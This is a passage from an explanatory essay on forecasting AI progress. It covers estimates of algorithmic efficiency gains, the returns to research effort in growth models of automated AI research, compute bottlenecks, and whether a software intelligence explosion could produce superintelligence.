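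Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching from the LSTM to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain at that scale. Correcting how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training text gave another 3.7-fold. Until 2022, the leading advice had favoured model size too heavily, which wasted more computation as models grew. All other changes contributed about 2.6-fold, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

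The exact figures are very uncertain because the experiments stop at about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used in 2023, and the result depends heavily on the slopes of the curves. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the small-scale measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Tadepalli cites a total of 6,930 from the same work. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in these tests, so the breakdown is more reliable than the total. The study also covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data.

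If the finding holds, new algorithms have helped people with small computers much less than the headline rates imply. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress gave perhaps a 20-fold gain. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance every two years, gives a 32-fold gain over the same period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. A laboratory working at the larger scale would gain far more from this method than a hobbyist would.

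Laboratories would also gain less from better algorithms if their computing power stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, ability stops rising when compute is fixed, however good the algorithms become. Tadepalli calculates that algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale were only about 9% a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, on a constant budget, a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute would take about 14 years instead of the 4.6 in the table.

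This bound is pessimistic because it leaves out most gains from data and post-training, and because even a constant budget buys more computation each year as chips improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers short of computation might also find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### How much of the gain is better data?

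The term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading, because the estimates also include gains from better training data, which reduces the computation a model needs. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounted for the larger part. Developers had moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models. Millidge also saw signs that new architectures and training methods were beginning to contribute more.

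Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then training models on combinations of old and new. At their largest scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, and switching recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Making both changes gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. This works out to 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual threefold annual rate on a logarithmic scale.

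Patel and Han used small models and fairly easy multiple-choice tests, so they caution against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many inventions of the period kept training stable on enormous numbers of chips, which doesn't show up as an efficiency gain in a small experiment. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

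Better data helps small companies and lone programmers more directly than an architecture whose benefits depend on scale, because anyone can download a public dataset. But these datasets are mostly selected from the same scrapes of the web, and filtering a fixed stock of text can improve it only so much. Patel and Han didn't test whether text generated by models can sustain the gains.

### Why a cheaper ability says little about a new one

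The computation needed to match an old ability can fall very quickly. Mertens and colleagues looked at the smallest models that scored at least 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models. Among major developers, the computation needed for that score fell 50-fold in about two years. Including smaller developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Over the same period, the computation behind the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation, so developers were relying mostly on larger training runs to beat old models.

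That share is probably out of date. The comparison ends with GPT-4.5, which was inefficient even by OpenAI's standards, and it includes few of the models that reason at length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that ability at the frontier rises by about 0.55 points a year, and that better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.30 points a year even if training compute had not grown. The Epoch AI essay adds that models had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better algorithms do advance the frontier, perhaps as much as added compute does, but the rate at which they reduce the compute needed for an existing ability is a poor measure of that advance.

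One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and needed only 3% of the original's training computation. Distillation can't help anyone build the first superintelligence, because it requires a larger model that has already been trained. But it could let developers build the second with far less computation, which would shorten the wait for small companies and lone programmers.

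To predict a date from falling compute requirements, researchers also need to know the starting requirement. They can calculate how much compute it takes to match AlexNet's performance because AlexNet exists, but they have no such figure for superintelligence.

Current methods may not reach superintelligence with any amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues note that their measure of efficiency breaks down when an older method stops improving before it reaches the required performance, because no amount of computation would then be enough. If current methods level off below superintelligence, making them a million times more efficient won't produce it, and someone would have to find a method that keeps improving for longer.

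### Small steps and rare breakthroughs

The measured trends look smooth enough to extend. Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Evidence from older fields seems to support this view. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 comparison by Katja Grace, which covered chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. It found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they usually came in small increments. Grace warned that these figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the fields that improve fastest.

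For language models, the case for a few large breakthroughs is stronger. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer gave about a 7-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. They assumed that its advantage was the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with scale and attributed 72% of the progress they could account for to the transformer, again comparing logarithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical review, also says the transformer made a huge difference, and estimates that later improvements to the core learning method have given perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018.

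A single breakthrough can produce a smooth trend if its value grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, only because the transformer's advantage widens as training runs grow, but stays flat relative to an ordinary transformer of the same size. Some of the steady progress of the past decade may therefore come from the growing advantage of the transformer, which was published in 2017.

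New ideas have still arrived since then. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests, equal to about two years of progress at threefold a year. AI might also produce more ideas of both kinds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes more efficient training and entirely new paradigms among the advances that automated research could produce.

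Small improvements and larger training runs may sustain the trend for another year or two, but over ten years much depends on whether researchers keep making major discoveries. Another discovery worth as much as the transformer could bring the date forward by about five years at the threefold rate. Developers might not recognise it at first, because a method that excels at large scale can look ordinary in a small test. If no such discovery comes and training runs stop growing, algorithms could improve much more slowly than any of the headline estimates.

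## Could AI that does AI research shorten the step?

People did most of the research behind today's measured rates of algorithmic progress. A laboratory that wanted more research had to hire more researchers, and good ones are scarce. Once an AI can do the work, the laboratory can run more copies of it instead. Each efficiency gain then lets the same chips run more copies, which can look for further gains.

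This loop could compress years of progress into months, or it could slow down because each gain is harder to find than the last. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software, without new hardware. They focus on software because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company can use better software almost immediately, while adding computing power requires years of manufacturing and construction.

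### The growth model

Most calculations start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives technological progress:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the level of software. A doubles if a new method needs half the computation for the same result. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The left-hand side is the speed at which the software improves.

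The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. People working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate, which should bring λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development had needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. AI research has probably used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an improvement developers can discover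 only once.

With a fixed number of human researchers, then, progress slows. AI changes this because the supply of labour grows with the software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step: the total AI labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

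Dividing by A gives the software's growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If C stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A when λ is larger than β, stays constant when they are equal, and falls when λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, fully automated research speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that full automation doesn't guarantee an r above 1, so an explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, though Good had written that it "unquestionably" would.

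*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with AIs that write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

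If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers more than doubles each time. Tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and a 50% increase to an r of about 1.7.

### What the difference does to the wait

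Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. If λ − β is 0.5, each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If it is −0.1, each takes about 7% longer. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 months | 5 days | 13 months |
| 0.1 | 3.7 months | 2.1 months | 30 months |
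| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.1 | 4.3 months | 7.5 months | 56 months |

A strong feedback loop shortens the wait by more than two years compared with steady growth, and a weak one shortens it by ten months. Moving from −0.1 to 0.1 cuts the wait almost in half, but no published estimate is precise enough to tell those two values apart. In the top row, the model is no longer realistic by the tenth doubling, which takes five days, because a large training run can now take three months or more.

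### A larger workforce from the start

The table starts from a four-month doubling, which is close to the faster estimates of today's pace. Progress could start much faster than that with the first AI that can do all of AI research, because a company could immediately run many copies of it.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, and a tenfold margin of error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

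The estimate assumes an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until better software made them more efficient.

A workforce 1,000 times as large may speed up research by much less than 1,000 times. According to Jones's equation, it would make progress 1,000 times as fast if λ were 1, 32 times as fast at 0.5, and 4 times as fast at 0.2. Eth and Davidson suggest that the doubling time for software might fall from roughly six months to roughly one or two months. That guess is cautious for a workforce of this size and would fit a λ of only about 0.2.

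The starting pace can matter as much as r. If the first doubling takes one month instead of four, every duration in the table shrinks to a quarter. The duration in the bottom row, where progress slows down, is then 14 months, about the same as the duration in the top row with the slower start.

Eth and Davidson work through both outcomes, assuming that the first doubling takes one month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in its first year and much more slowly afterwards. They very roughly compare that first year with a year of present-day AI progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and ten doublings would take less than three months. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration, but full automation could still be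 followed by a year or so of very fast progress.

### Estimating r from human research

Estimates of r come from research done by people, because nobody has yet run a leading laboratory without human researchers. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. To apply these estimates to AI, forecasters have to assume that automated research would face the same diminishing returns.

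The best-known estimate is for computer vision, where Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people who published on computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson report its median estimate of r as 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

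They also made a much cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. They advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt".

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgment. They thought that improvements made after the main training run, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss, might each double r, which led them to a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers couldn't keep running more and larger experiments. The lower range applies to an explosion through software alone, and it includes values both above and below the threshold.

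*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added an estimate for language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table compares two of these with other estimates, including the one Davidson and Houlden used in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to simulate how long an explosion might last.

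| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the table contains less evidence than it seems to. Three of the five rows concern the same field, and only the language-model range is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for reinforcement learning, for example, runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

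### Why the ranges are so wide

Paper counts are a poor measure of the effort behind a technology. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information past layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out, but a wider count would include many papers that contributed nothing to language models. The error could raise or lower r, depending on which group of researchers grew faster.

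The data on progress are just as limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, not yearly measurements, so they assumed that software had improved at a constant pace. They consider the evidence for this assumption quite weak and note that reasoning models may have sped up progress.

They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. Because growth compounds, they compared the logarithms of these rates. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96, roughly half their estimate for language models based on counting papers.

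Historical values may be too high for an explosion on fixed hardware, partly because researchers had more chips every year and some of their inventions brought gains only in larger training runs. If automated research also needs ever more computing power for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's values could fall to a third of their size, which would put all of them below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite results from two models of the same four companies.

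Jones's equation may not hold at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an explosion would multiply both many times over. The equation also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

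Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of the existing data would add little, and they call for experiments. A laboratory could, for example, give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. This would directly measure how far good ideas can replace large experiments. However, testing the results at full scale would take as much computation as training a leading model.

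### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how soon progress would become ten times as fast after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, and added up nine doublings to be safe. The total is 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

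The calculation is correct, but a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make the pace less than double. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 in earlier work unrealistic. They hope the data can still determine the ratio of λ to β, even though it can't determine either number separately.

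The ratio shows whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. With the same r of about 1.4 and a λ of 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. With a λ of 0.5, it takes about 44 months. The time also depends on the starting pace. If the first doubling takes 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023, the original time rises from 17 months to 32.

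On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from the pace set by today's human researchers and don't account for millions of AI researchers suddenly joining them. Including those would make the tenfold pace arrive sooner, perhaps much sooner. Their estimate of a year and a half assumes that r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. It is more useful as an illustration of how fast the loop could run than as a forecast.

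The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because any fixed set of chips has some limit to what it can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can automate AI research. They argue that humans are probably the first species on Earth intelligent enough for science, not the most intelligent possible. The distance to the limit matters for timing, because an explosion that stalls after three doublings makes the software only eight times as efficient.

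### Many weak researchers and one excellent one

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford, which is implausible. Similarly, a vast number of copies of a mediocre AI may never match an excellent one.

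Tadepalli therefore treats AI research as a collection of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, so more AI labour can still make up for lower quality on that task, but no amount of it can complete a task that AI can't do.

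Tasks that only people can do limit how far efficiency alone can raise research output, even if people spend all their time on those tasks. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of it on another, unlimited AI labour could raise output to only about six times what people produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them.

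Capability alone fails for a different reason. When AI learns to do more of the tasks, the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more work. The workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles. An explosion requires both to exceed 1, and the lower of the two determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. Tadepalli's baseline figures are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Doubling cumulative research effort would therefore raise the ceiling about 11-fold but make AI only 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold break-even point.

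To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the model's six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. The resulting 95% intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
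| Neither above 1 | 7% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli cautions against treating that share as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more reliable, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

### The data behind the two returns

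Efficiency returns are the yearly growth of efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, divided by the yearly growth of research labour, 0.86. This means AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the number of researchers rose about 2.4-fold. The result is about 1.07, so a small error in either rate could push it below 1.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling cost of answering graduate-level science questions with open-weight models, after allowing for better chips. This estimate is the closest to what the model requires, the efficiency of running AI, but it covers only a few AI models between April 2024 and November 2025. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half equally: one for language models, one for image classifiers, and one for the improvements in language models that don't depend on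 the size of the training run.

Used alone, the estimates would give very different efficiency returns: 1.36 with the science questions, 1.15 with the language models, 1.07 with the image classifiers, and only about 0.1 with the improvements that don't depend on scale. The last estimate leaves out most gains from data, but it comes closest to describing a software intelligence explosion, in which training runs can't grow.

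The figure for research labour is just as open to dispute. It reflects rapid hiring at leading laboratories since late 2022, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that rate instead would raise the estimate of efficiency returns to about 4.4. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would lower it to 0.8. There is a case for either change, since laboratories borrow ideas from the whole field but also depend on their own experiments.

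Tadepalli had no list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so he measured capability with METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To convert this into a share of research, Tadepalli estimated how human working hours divide between short and long tasks. On the baseline estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to larger training runs, which couldn't keep growing on fixed hardware.

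The weakest part of the estimate is the distribution of long tasks. Tadepalli fitted it to the 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times, but only 15 of these take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last months. METR's tasks also have a clearer scope than most real work and are more often scored automatically. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4.

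Nor has anyone measured how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of it on another, so Tadepalli borrowed a value from models of the whole economy. If tasks couldn't make up for each other at all, capability returns would again be about 1.4. With both pessimistic settings, they would fall to about 0.5, which is below the threshold, so capability's margin over it is wide but not safe.

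Efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress produced one.

### Before research is fully automated

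Tadepalli's condition concerns the long run, so it doesn't show whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses this by breaking the loop into links. Better algorithms raise AI's abilities, and greater abilities speed up the search for algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of the links gives the strength of the loop. Improvements to algorithms also make later ones harder to find, and the loop has to outweigh that effect.

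On current data, the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate based on reports by AI engineers puts the gain at about 9%, though it is rising. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. It describes the link from AI's abilities to the speed of algorithmic progress as the least certain.

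This is consistent with Tadepalli's baseline. AI can speed up research only slightly while people still do many of the tasks, but much more once people do only a few. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough around the time of human-level AI.

### From more researchers to a superintelligence

When software becomes 1,024 times as efficient, the same chips can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers, but this alone doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the standard model a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. The model may understate what would happen, because the AIs could put some of their effort into building more intelligent successors whenever that was more productive.

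To cover that case, Chan and colleagues let A stand for the efficiency of training instead, and assume the laboratory uses each improvement to train a more capable AI on the same hardware. The equation keeps its form only if research output rises in proportion to those gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, progress could accelerate faster than the model implies. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r if intelligence were the right measure.

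Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency but doesn't settle this, because capability in that model covers only tasks people can already do. An AI with better judgment than any human about which experiments to run would count only as more efficient. Such judgment could matter a great deal after AI reaches the human level, and the 49% leaves out most of its effect.

The acceleration might also stay within AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, such as finding faster algorithms, from the broad ones that most other work requires. AIs could get far better at the narrow ones without improving much at the broad ones. A laboratory might then build a superhuman AI researcher within months of automating its research and still wait years for an AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

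## How much would limited computing power and long training runs slow it down?

Even if AI does all the research, a laboratory still has to test ideas on computers and train each new model. The growth model behind r leaves out both steps. Chips take years to manufacture and install, so a laboratory that automates its research could have millions of AI researchers sharing the machines that a few thousand people used before.

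### Ten times the researchers, the same computers

Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas, rather than to train or run the final model. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more experiment compute. If researchers and compute are substitutes, the larger staff can make up for the missing compute by planning experiments more carefully, stopping hopeless ones early and working out some answers on paper. If they are complements, neither is much use without the other, so the new researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

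Economists describe the cases in between with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weight on both inputs, the usual formula is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. K and L are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines F. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew and experiment compute stayed the same.

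| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no faster | no faster | no faster |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | no ceiling |

The 0.71 figure is close to an estimate for American factories that some sceptics have applied to AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites economic estimates that would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the original pace. A laboratory near its ceiling would also eventually slow down again, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and adding researchers would no longer make up for that.

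### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more computing per employee if it can replace people with machines, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

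In the first model, the input is the total computing available for research. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that research computing per employee rose about sixfold when wages doubled relative to the price of computing.

The second model replaces total computing with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error easily includes zero, so researchers and these experiments look like almost perfect complements.

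The two results have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition still applies, so fully automated research speeds up when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research speeds up indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human team of fixed size could then also set off an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. For example, if computing makes up two-thirds of the effort, r must be above 3. The same adjustment cut the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* to a third of their size.

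Neither estimate is solid. No company in the sample published how much computing it used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate is doubtful because accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if total computing were the right input. A different way of calculating computing prices also lowered the first estimate to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, though 1 is still within the margin of error.

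### How small can a useful experiment be?

Suppose a company has a third as much compute for experiments as its largest training run uses. If it can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of that run, it can run 333 of them. If its algorithms then become twice as efficient, it can run 667 experiments on models as capable as the old ones. But it will also train a final model with twice the effective compute, and if experiments have to stay at a thousandth of that to be useful, it can still run only 333.

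The company can run more experiments only if its researchers learn to predict the final AI model from ever smaller ones, first at a two-thousandth of its size and then at a four-thousandth. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that this ratio never improves. Their first model doesn't tie experiments to the size of the final AI model.

There are good reasons to think the ratio can improve. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly find better ways to do it. Forethought points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell sharply. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

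That history would be hard to explain if researchers and large experiments were perfect complements. It is easier to reconcile with a partial bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same years and could have hidden the bottleneck's effect. The evidence that algorithms improved at a steady pace is also thin.

Small experiments are doubtful guides mainly because some of the best methods, like the transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale. An automated laboratory that relied on small tests could miss the next such method. But if the hardware were fixed, the amount of physical computation in the largest training run would stop growing, so experiments near that scale would at least stop getting scarcer.

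More capable AIs might also need fewer experiments. Economists' estimates of σ describe what happens when a company hires more workers of the same kind, usually when the ratio of workers to machines only doubles. An automated laboratory would have more researchers, and they would also think faster and choose experiments better. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

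Forethought concludes that σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1 and that limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages. The second conclusion looks optimistic under the formula, because with 1,000 times as many researchers, progress is already three times slower at 0.83 than at 1, and with 100,000 times as many, 16 times slower. Forethought very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. METR (2026) lists a shortage of experiments among several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but doesn't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

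### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Time is a separate constraint. In the growth equation, software improves continuously, and each gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI helps design a successor, which can't start work until the company has trained it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines how explosive the growth can become.

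In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinite. Ord points out that this results from the equation's particular form. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it has risen about 310-fold, compared with threefold at a constant 10% a month. The growth rate keeps rising, but ability never becomes infinite on any date.

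A small change to the equation has a similar effect. If there are A researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then dA/dt = A × log A. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every later date.

Ord then models improvement as a series of separate rounds and proves that an asymptote requires the gains to add up to more than any finite amount and the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months. Even if each round adds only a fixed amount, the AI passes every level before the six months are over. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same pattern in 1985 for AIs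 that speed up the development of their own chips.

If every round of improvement takes three months, only four fit into a year. Even if each round made the AI a thousand times as capable, its capability at the end of the year would still be finite. For capability to grow without limit in a finite time, the rounds would have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

The asymptote affects the date of superintelligence less than this might suggest. In every row of the table, the first round takes three months and each round doubles effective compute, but only the last row has an asymptote.

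| Length of later rounds | Rounds in the first year | Time to a 1,000-fold rise | Time to a million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three months | 4 | 30 months | 60 months |
| Halving each time, but never under half a month | 16 | 8.8 months | 13.8 months |
| A half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on | 30 | 8.8 months | 10.8 months |
| Halving each time without limit | endless | 6 months | 6 months |

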